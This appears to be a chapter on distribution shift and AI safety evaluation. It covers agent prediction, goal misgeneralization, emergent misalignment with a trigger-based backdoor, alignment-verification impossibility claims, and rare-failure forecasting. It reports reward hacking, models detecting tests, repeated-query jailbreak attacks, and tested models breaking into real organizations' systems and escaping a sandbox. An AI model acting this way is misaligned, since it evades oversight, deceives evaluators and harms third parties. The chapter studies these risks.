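| Assumption | What unlabeled test inputs can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Whether known groups of inputs are much more common than in training | Whether the labeling rule is still the same |
| Sparsity | Whether the features that the learned rule uses have the same joint distribution | Which features the true rule uses |
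| Fixed order of difficulty | How long the new inputs are | Whether the true rule is as simple as the bound requires |
| Permission to abstain | Where the candidate rules that fit the training data disagree | Whether the true rule is one of the candidates |
| Accept-or-reject test | Whether the relevant averages match those in training | How large $\lambda$ is |
| Distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | How far each new input is from the training inputs | Whether an input close to the training inputs is really familiar |
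| Limited omitted variables | How much the measured features have shifted | How strongly the unmeasured ones affect the loss |

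## Predicting what an AI agent will do in a new situation

The guarantees so far limit how often a classifier gives the wrong label. People who deploy an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, also want to know which action it will choose in a situation it has never faced. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer about that choice from the agent's past behaviour.

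Bellot and colleagues describe the agent with a *causal world model*, which is a list of variables, each with a formula that calculates its value from other variables and hidden factors. To predict the effect of a drug that sets everybody's blood pressure to some level, one replaces the formula for blood pressure with that level and recalculates everything that depends on it. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its model. They use the model only to describe behaviour and make no claim about how the agent works inside.

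### Which actions an observer can rule out

An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for the observable consequences of each action there. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is grounded, which they consider reasonable if it was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They also assume that the observer knows the utility the agent maximizes and has unlimited data on the consequences of every possible action in that environment.

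In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to treat as many patients successfully as it can. The patients fall into five equally large groups that nobody can tell apart beforehand. Two groups have blood pressure level 1, and the other three have level 0. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The table shows two internal models that the AI might have. Each pair lists the result of treatment A first and the result of treatment B second.

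| Group | Blood pressure without the drug | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails, works | Fails, works | Fails, works |
| 2 | 0 | Fails, works | Fails, fails | Works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | Works, fails | Fails, works | Works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | Works, works | Works, works | Works, works |
| 5 | 0 | Fails, fails | Fails, works | Works, fails |
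| Success rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Both models give the same results without the drug, so no amount of behaviour observed in that environment can show which one an AI has. With the drug, an AI with the first model chooses B and an AI with the second chooses A.

The data limit how far the models can diverge. The drug changes nothing for groups 1 and 4, where B works for both and A works for one. For the other three groups, a grounded model can predict anything. In the worst case for B, A works for all three and B for none, so A works for four of the five groups and B for two, which puts B behind by 0.4. In the worst case for A, B works for all three and A for none, which puts A behind by 0.8. Bellot and colleagues call this difference in expected utility the *preference gap*. B's lead over A can therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, compared with −1 to 1 without any data.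 The range is narrower, but the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for an intervention that sets some variables to known values $z$. Let $c$ be what the agent observes before acting, and let $P_d$ be the probabilities in the original environment when the agent takes action $d$. Write $p_d$ for the probability of $z$ under $P_d$, $q_d$ for the probability of $c$ and $z$ together, and $u_d$ for the agent's expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, when both occur. The observer can rule out action $d^*$ if and only if some other action $d$ satisfies

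$$\frac{q_d\,u_d}{1-p_d+q_d} \;>\; \frac{1-p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}\,u_{d^*}}{1-p_{d^*}+q_{d^*}}.$$

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility that $d$ can have in any model that fits the data, and the second is the highest that $d^*$ can have. So the observer can rule out $d^*$ exactly when the worst case for some other action $d$ is better than the best case for $d^*$.

If the agent observes nothing beforehand and each action either succeeds or fails, the condition becomes much simpler:

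$$P_d(z,\text{success}) + P_{d^*}(z,\text{failure}) > 1.$$

As long as the treatments don't affect blood pressure, this can hold only if more than half of the patients have level 1 without the drug. In the example only 40% do, so the observer couldn't have ruled out a treatment even if it had failed for all of these patients and the other had always worked. If instead 80% had level 1, and one treatment worked for 95% of them and the other for 30%, the sum would be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 1.32, and every grounded agent would prefer the first treatment by at least 0.32.

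### What narrows or widens the range

Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range of predictions. Suppose a programme will fix both the blood pressure and the diet of all patients, and only 30% of them have that combination now. Data from these patients can't rule out the agent choosing either treatment. But if the agent has also worked in a hospital that sets everyone's diet to the programme's, and 80% of the patients there have the blood pressure the programme will set, the previous calculation rules out one treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds from several environments are tighter than bounds from one.

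Knowledge of causes can help even more. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, the patients who already have level 1 would be representative of everyone who takes the drug. B works for all of these patients and A works for half, so the agent would choose B. But this prediction requires that the agent's own model exclude such hidden factors, not just that the observer know there are none.

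Most real cases are less favourable than the example. The table shows how the bounds change under weaker assumptions.

| Situation | Lowest possible lead of B over A | Lowest possible lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, drug sets blood pressure to level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the agent's probabilities can be off by 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| The same as the first row, but the agent maximizes a proxy that counts at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
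| No drug, but a new population in which 90% of patients have level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.56 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, and nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

(For the second row, Bellot and colleagues report −0.55 and −0.88, because they searched a random sample of the possible probabilities and missed the extremes.)

The last row is a separate theorem. If the observer knows only which variables will change, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any action.

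The row about the proxy matters most for AI safety, because developers rarely know exactly what a trained system maximizes. Bellot and colleagues take it as a sign that useful bounds are possible even then. But under the assumption in that row, neither bound can rise above zero, because an agent that counts every outcome as a success satisfies the assumption and has no preference between treatments. The observer therefore can't rule out anything without also having a limit on how often the agent counts a real failure as a success. If that limit is 10%, the lower bound on the preference in the earlier calculation falls from 0.32 to about 0.19, which is still enough for a prediction.

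Other parts of the agent's model are harder to infer. An observer might want to know what share of patients the medical AI expects treatment B to harm when A would have helped them. In the table, that share is a fifth (group 3). From the success rates of 40% for A and 60% for B, an observer can conclude only that it is between 0% and 40%. (The general formula for harm that Bellot and colleagues print is wrong, because it gives 100% harm for two treatments that both always work.) An observer can never tell from the AI's behaviour whether it expects that a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to another social group.

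These bounds cover every internal model that fits the data, however contrived, so they are open to the same objection as the no-free-lunch theorems. Training presumably favours some models over others, and someone who knew which ones could predict more. But this requires an assumption about inductive bias, which needs its own evidence. An observer might get that evidence by examining the agent's internals, which Bellot and colleagues hope their results will encourage researchers to do. If a wrong choice does little harm, it would often be enough to try the agent on a few patients who take the drug.

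### Agents that learned a different goal

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training was meant to teach. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic demonstration, using small agents that play video games. One agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but in the test it could be anywhere the character could reach.

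The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "move right" had earned the same reward in training, much as "cat or dog" and the reversed rule fit the same red-pixel photos. A program generated the training levels at random, so they varied greatly, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

This failure can be hard to detect from the score alone. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin is often in the way. The difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and that agent kept moving to the right after it had passed the coin. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat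 less often than the invisible one, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably, and increasing that percentage helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. That agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

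Two percent is far too little data by the standard of Theorem 1. But the theorem allows for hidden factors that make those levels unrepresentative, and there were none here because a program had placed the coins at random. The repair also required the developers to think of the right feature to vary, so it can't be used for a feature nobody has thought of.

The same method worked less well in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go there. They then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. They were somewhat surprised that the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer reliably earned the reward.

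In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow line, and the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. It consistently preferred colour to shape, but the reward in training gives no reason to expect that preference. Predicting it would require knowing the biases of that network and training method.

Some of these failures were predictable in general terms. Other researchers had already suggested the cheese experiment and another in which an agent rewarded for opening chests learned to collect more keys than it could use. They had noticed that two goals would earn the same reward, so the agent might learn the wrong one, but Langosco and colleagues point out that this isn't enough to know that it will.

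### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have found a change in language models' behaviour that almost nobody had predicted. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as recommending dangerous acts or arguing that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions chosen beforehand, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

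Two controls narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code in general wasn't responsible. The insecure code alone wasn't responsible either, because the effect almost disappeared when Betley and colleagues kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a class on computer security. The misalignment apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. In another experiment, the model was trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Its other answers were then misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

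The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, and the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The effect occurred even in a model with half a billion parameters. The version of the original work that *Nature* published in January 2026 reported rates of up to 50% for some models.

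One explanation is that a language model learns many characters, or *personas*, from its pretraining text, and that the fine-tuning examples make a malicious one more active. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) gives evidence for this. It identifies a pattern of internal activity typical of text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the misalignment.

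This explains how the model could become broadly misaligned, but a model could also have learned to give bad answers only in the area it was trained on. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later showed that this narrow solution exists, but they had to penalise changes in behaviour elsewhere to get it. The broad solution fit the fine-tuning data equally well with smaller changes to the model's parameters, and the model's inductive bias favoured it. A simplicity bias therefore doesn't always favour the rule that people want.

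Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while working on a different question. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Some people had speculated earlier that a language model could switch from a helpful character to its opposite, but they hadn't predicted that insecure code would cause this, or how often it would happen.

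Generalization can be regular without being predictable. This effect has a pattern, recurs across models and datasets, and makes sense in hindsight, yet experts didn't expect it. Experience makes the red-pixel case easy to predict, but nobody had that kind of experience with this fine-tuning.

Since then, prediction has improved. If the effect spreads because of the intention that a bad-looking action implies, then telling a model during training that the action is acceptable should stop the spread. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had then begun to sabotage other work. When the training prompts allowed the cheating, the model still cheated, but the sabotage mostly disappeared. A successful prediction like this supports the explanation better than an account made up afterwards. But researchers could make the prediction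 only after someone had discovered the effect by accident.

### Impossibility claims about alignment itself

Some authors go further and argue, mainly from results in computer science, that nobody could ever verify that an advanced AI system is aligned. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-hard, as is finding the smallest automaton that fits some data, so probably no method for either problem is fast in every case.

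Neither result implies that any particular system is impossible to check. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that ignores its input and prints 0 will never print 1. Programmers have also proved much longer programs correct. So a claim that no procedure works for a particular system needs more support than a theorem that no single procedure works for all systems.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification procedure can run in a reasonable time while never certifying a misaligned system and never rejecting an aligned one. The first of the argument's two parts uses the hardness results. Agarwal acknowledges that current language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them and only NP-hardness does.

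The second part is meant to hold even if computation were no obstacle. A procedure with limited time can test only finitely many inputs, so a misaligned system could give the same answers as an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that answer 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Systems with $\theta$ up to 0.05 count as aligned. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only for numbers between the two, so a tester who tries none of those numbers can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

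But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system, so the verifier could read $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05. The proof works only for a verifier limited to testing inputs. Even that verifier could test the input 0.05. The system outputs 1 if $\theta$ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so this one test correctly classifies every system except the one with $\theta$ exactly 0.05. Agarwal gets a larger gap by choosing the boundary of alignment after the verifier has chosen its tests. Where the standard is known, this part of the argument has little bearing on what a verifier can do with a system's code. It does describe the situation of testers quite well when the system is a huge network that nobody can interpret.

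Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network of 32 hidden units and two inputs. A fast verification method certified a safety property on 49% of the region where it was supposed to hold, but was inconclusive on 64% or more of it. Agarwal presents this as confirming the impossibility result, but a slower method could determine whether the property holds. Such a network divides the plane into at most 529 pieces and is linear on each, so a computer can check them all almost instantly. The network may also have lacked the property, since its accuracy was only 95%.

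The paper's practical advice is sounder. Agarwal lists what remains possible without one of the three properties. One option is a proof for a limited set of inputs, though Agarwal notes that ensuring the set matches the inputs in deployment can be harder than the verification. The paper also asks developers to state what their safety claims leave out.

Another response to Rice's theorem is to build systems in a way that makes a proof of alignment possible. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI models, but point out that developers can still construct infinitely many provably aligned systems by combining operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every system to halt after finitely many steps. They are right that such a construction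 is possible, which refutes the claim that verified alignment is logically impossible. But it doesn't help much with today's language models, which developers train rather than assemble from proven parts. Someone would also have to define alignment precisely enough to prove it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such a proof covers one fixed system, while a general AI will modify itself. No algorithm can decide for every self-modifying system whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita therefore concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given lasting certification.

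The conclusion doesn't follow for individual systems. If an AI can rewrite any part of itself except a filter that blocks a certain command, and every output has to pass through that filter, it will provably never issue the command, however much its other behaviour changes. An AI could also install only those new versions that come with a checkable proof of safety, though it would then reject some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita discusses arrangements of this kind and counts each as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. If a system with a fixed filter no longer counts as general, the result is partly a matter of definition. It is still a useful warning that a certificate for one version of a system doesn't automatically cover later versions.

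*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the same jump when it argues from the results of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. These results show that there are questions about such a system that no general method can answer, but they don't show that the questions people care about are among them. In the medical example, an observer can sometimes predict the choice with certainty.

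#### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping of these claims, giving five arguments that safe and highly capable AI is impossible. One is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all settings of a network's parameters, so a random setting would have no chance of being safe. But the proof outline shows only that the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is infinitely thin, and the regions on both sides of a thin boundary can be large, as when a line divides a field. If a network is safe by a clear margin on a bounded set of inputs, sufficiently small changes to its parameters leave it safe, so the safe region has some volume.

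Yao's own simulation is also evidence against the claim that safe policies have measure zero. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold, but the expected number would be zero if the claim were true. Yao treats the result as support for the claim because the share is small. Even a tiny share would show little about trained systems, since training doesn't pick parameters at random. Treating training as a random draw also undermined the strict counting argument for scheming.

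A second argument is that verifying that a policy is safe is *coNP-complete*. Yao shows how to turn any logical formula into an AI policy that is safe exactly if the formula is true for all values of its variables. A fast method for verifying every policy would therefore also quickly determine whether any formula is always true, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The argument is sound as a claim about all policies, but it doesn't establish that a policy produced by ordinary training is as hard to check as the hardest formulas.

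Yao adds that the theorem still holds when a small error rate is acceptable, and that society will demand error rates below one in a billion. But the theorem applies only if the accepted error rate is smaller than the smallest nonzero rate a policy can have. If the inputs are strings of $m$ bits, all equally likely, that smallest rate is $2^{-m}$. One in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only if the inputs have at most 29 bits, and a computer can check all 537 million inputs of that length. For longer inputs, about three billion random tests without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. That is a lot of tests, but the number doesn't grow with the length of the input. The main difficulty is that the tests have to come from the distribution the system will meet in use.

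Yao's defence of worst-case analysis is more persuasive than the theorems. Rare inputs seldom come up for an ordinary program, but a capable AI with the wrong goal may search for situations in which its safeguards fail. It may also behave well in tests and differently afterwards. If so, its average performance on past inputs is a poor guide to its future behaviour, and how much weight to give rare failures is a separate question.

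This defence, however, concerns the worst input for a given system, while the hardness results concern the worst system that a verifier might have to check. An AI that seeks out edge cases makes unusual inputs more common, but that doesn't make its own network encode a logic puzzle. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites both Agarwal and Yao to support the view that general guarantees are out of reach, but adds that their results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

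Sabotage is the one case in which the worst possible system is the relevant one. Yao describes a policy with a hidden trigger protected by cryptography, so that finding the trigger is as hard as breaking the cryptography. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce such a policy, but a person who wanted to sabotage a system might build one, and so might a capable AI that helps build its successor. A verifier who receives a finished network from an untrusted source therefore has good reason to take these theorems seriously. Developers who control the training can instead keep a record of the data and code used, and restrict who or what can change them.

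## When rare failures matter more than the average

Suppose a system fails once in ten million uses. If its developer runs 100,000 tests, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 1%. If people then use the system a billion times, it will fail about 100 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models process billions of queries a day but are typically tested on sets of hundreds or thousands. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

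### What a clean test record shows

A developer who has seen no failures in $n$ tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, as Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. But that still allows up to 30,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in ten million takes 30 million tests without a failure.

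In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could test life-critical software enough to establish its reliability. For example, showing that a flight computer fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Developers of language models can test faster, because they can run many conversations at once.

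The $3/n$ limit applies to real use only if each use has the same chance of failure as each test, which is an assumption about distribution shift. Suppose all failures come from one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 tests but one in 100 uses. A failure rate of one in ten million during testing then becomes one in 100,000 in use, so a billion uses produce 10,000 failures instead of 100. If the tests contain no such requests, passing even a trillion of them provides no evidence about how the system handles those requests.

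The tests also have to be independent. If a developer runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each to get 100,000 tests, and failure depends mainly on the prompt, the limit is closer to 3 in 1,000. Someone has to notice the failures, too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a grader catches only half of a model's failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

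Independence matters after release as well. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses, and says that this assumes independent events. The expected number is actually the same without that assumption, but the timing of the failures can differ. A hundred failures could be spread over a year, or they could all happen in one afternoon if some event puts every copy of a model in the same unfamiliar situation.

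### How rare cases become common

Several things can make bad cases much more common in use than in tests, even if the AI doesn't search for ways around its safeguards as it does in Yao's argument.

One reason rare failures can matter more than the average is that attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000. Someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting an answer. In experiments with Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, Jones and colleagues found that a simulated attacker could make success as likely as they wanted by making enough attempts, even when no single query worked reliably. The simulated attackers didn't adapt their queries to the model's answers, but real attackers can.

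Training can search for bad cases in much the same way. Suppose a task is too hard for a model to solve honestly, but the automatic grader wrongly gives full marks to one in 10,000 bad answers. An optimizer that tries 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets full marks, and if it does, training will make similar answers more common. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well without doing what the developers wanted. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. This "calculator hacking" was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 models they studied.

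An agent's own actions also affect which situations it meets next. Williams and colleagues say that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. If each of 200 actions has a 0.1% chance of leading to a situation the testers never considered, about 18% of runs will reach one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that something like this happened during testing itself. The company had asked Claude models to break into simulated computer systems and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment. When the models' search for their target led them to real systems, they mostly treated these as part of the exercise and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Fortune (2026)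 noted that this was the second such disclosure in a month, after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic found these intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure the damage, and the six runs weren't independent, since four affected the same organization. Another incident harmed a company whose existence the model hadn't recognized.

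The three models involved also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. One concluded that they were real and continued, one went back to concluding that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three incidents. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says the safeguards on its released models, which the tested models ran without, would have blocked the behaviour. This is the company's account of its own mistake, and it was still arranging an independent review at the time of the report.

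Finally, a failure can be rare in tests because the model recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs from every traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports some of this ability in all 12 models examined. For a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real one, each model rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones.

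Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize a test, and a model that recognizes one may not behave differently. If it does, the effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 conversations that it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. At GPT-5.2's detection rates, it would misbehave about once in 100,000 tests and about 95 times in 100,000 real conversations. The signs of a test are then like the red pixel, present throughout testing and absent afterwards, so running more tests of the same kind would not reveal how often the model misbehaves in real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) identifies the assumption at issue, that behaviour in tests is informative about behaviour in ordinary use.

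Williams and colleagues try to remove these signs by building tests from real conversations. They take the beginning of a conversation with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and check that reply for misbehaviour. On three measures of test awareness, the rates in these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

### Criteria between the average and the worst case

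Without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee low error on every input, and low average error on one distribution doesn't guarantee low average error on another. Researchers have therefore proposed several criteria that lie between the worst case and the average.

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, ask for a low average error under every test distribution that is spread widely enough over a known set of inputs. They measure the spread by *entropy* $H$, which is highest for the uniform distribution $u$, where all inputs are equally likely. The criterion is

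$$r(f;\gamma) = \max_{q:\; H(q)\,\ge\, H(u)-\gamma} R_q(f),$$

where $R_q(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ on distribution $q$. If $\gamma = \ln 2$, the test distribution may concentrate evenly on any half of the inputs, and if $\gamma = \ln 1000$, on any thousandth. As $\gamma$ grows, the criterion approaches the worst case.

If the error under the uniform distribution is $\varepsilon$, a simplified version of their bound is

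$$r(f;\gamma) \;\le\; \min\left\{\frac{\gamma+\ln 2}{-\ln \varepsilon},\;\; \varepsilon+\sqrt{\gamma/2}\right\}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\gamma = \ln 2$, the bound is 30%. This is fairly tight, because the worst distribution the entropy limit allows gives an error of about 28%. Reducing $\varepsilon$ a hundredfold, to 0.01%, only halves the bound to 15%. Even with this mild limit on concentration, a very low average error is compatible with a high error on another distribution.

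Setting aside the learner's inductive bias, Loukas and colleagues prove that uniform training data are best under this criterion if the learner can reach the same error on any training distribution. Real data are rarely uniform, so the researchers give more weight to unusual training examples. On wildlife photos from new cameras, this raised a score that counts all species equally from 31.0 to as much as 35.5 out of 100. It helped less with satellite images from new countries, many of which were unlike anything in the training data. The criterion deliberately leaves out attackers. An attacker who keeps sending one prompt that works produces a distribution with almost no spread.

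Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, study how a model's error varies between domains. They assume that the training and test domains are drawn at random from the same population. The *quantile risk* at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number $t$ such that the error is at most $t$ in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of domains. Suppose the domains are 100 hospitals, and a model's error rate is 5% at 90 of them, 10% at nine and 50% at one. Its average error is 5.9%, its quantile risk is 5% at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 10% at $\alpha = 0.99$, and its worst-case error is 50%.

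Eastwood and colleagues trained models to minimize quantile risk on wildlife photos from 243 cameras and tested them on 48 new cameras. The table shows the loss, where lower is better.

| Training method | Average over cameras | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 1.05 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
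| Quantile risk, $\alpha = 0.90$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile risk, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Here, the better results on the worst cameras did not make the average worse, though Eastwood and colleagues warn that 48 cameras may not be a representative sample. On a dataset of molecules, training with $\alpha = 0.99$ raised the average loss slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053, but reduced the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16.

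Estimating a high quantile requires data from many domains. An engineer needs a random sample of 299 cameras to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 1%. A million photos from ten cameras would not be enough, because they cover only ten domains. The estimate also assumes that the next domain comes from the same population as the sampled ones, which is false if it is of a new kind.

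Jones and colleagues forecast whether a behaviour that never occurred in testing will occur when there are many more queries. For each query, they estimate the probability $p$ of a bad output, which may be small but not zero, instead of just recording whether one occurred. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries using a result from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, $-\log p$ for the riskiest query shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

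Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a $p$ of 0.1%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a $p$ of 1%. Then $-\log_{10} p$ falls by a third, from 3 to 2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 1.33 at 10,000 queries and 0.89 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce a bad output about 13% of the time.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They tested the method on increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. They assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and leave shifts and adaptive attackers to future work. The method also relies on extrapolating a trend from the riskiest test queries, and no such trend exists if a hidden trigger always makes a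 model misbehave and no other query ever does.

Williams and colleagues used their simulated conversations to forecast how often three models would misbehave after release. Their 60 forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low (1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations instead of 35.2), apparently because the simulation didn't reproduce the model's working environment closely enough. They note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million, and that their forecasts apply only to the kind of conversations they sampled.

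### How stakes and reversibility decide

A critic can reply that anyone who plans for every conceivable case will never deploy anything, because every useful system does harm on some conceivable input. A ban on such systems would cover cars and medicines as well as AI. Not deploying a system can also do harm, such as when a diagnostic tool would have caught a tumour that went undetected. Eastwood and colleagues similarly say that worst-case training tends to produce overly cautious models that guard against unlikely outcomes. Safety engineers don't usually demand zero risk either. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, uses the standard that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Ashmore argues that measuring software reliability is important for showing that a system meets this standard, but is unlikely to be practical in every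 case.

A good average may not be enough, though the critic is right that worst-case planning needs limits. Suppose each use of a system is worth 10 cents and each failure costs $1,000. The system is worth using if it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to show this with 95% confidence, as long as the tests resemble real use. The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the cost of a failure, so if each failure costs $1 million, the same calculation requires 30 million.

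It also matters whether people can undo a failure. Suppose the developer of the system that fails once in ten million uses can repair the damage from the first failure and fix the cause within another million uses. The expected number of further failures in that time is only 0.1, so the developer can reasonably release the system and monitor it. But if nobody can undo a failure, the probability of having any failure at all must be kept low. Keeping it to 1% over a billion uses requires a failure rate of one in 100 billion, and it would take about 300 billion tests without a failure to show that the system achieves that rate.

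Between these extremes, the choice of criterion depends on who bears the losses and how use might differ from testing. A hospital where a model is wrong half the time gains nothing from its low error elsewhere, so a high quantile suits hospitals better than an average, and Eastwood and colleagues suggest that people could set the level for medical uses. If the inputs will be varied but in unknown proportions, the criterion of Loukas and colleagues suits better. If the main worry is the number of uses, a forecast of rare behaviours is the natural choice. None of the three is enough against a determined attacker or a model that behaves differently in tests, because both can break their assumptions.

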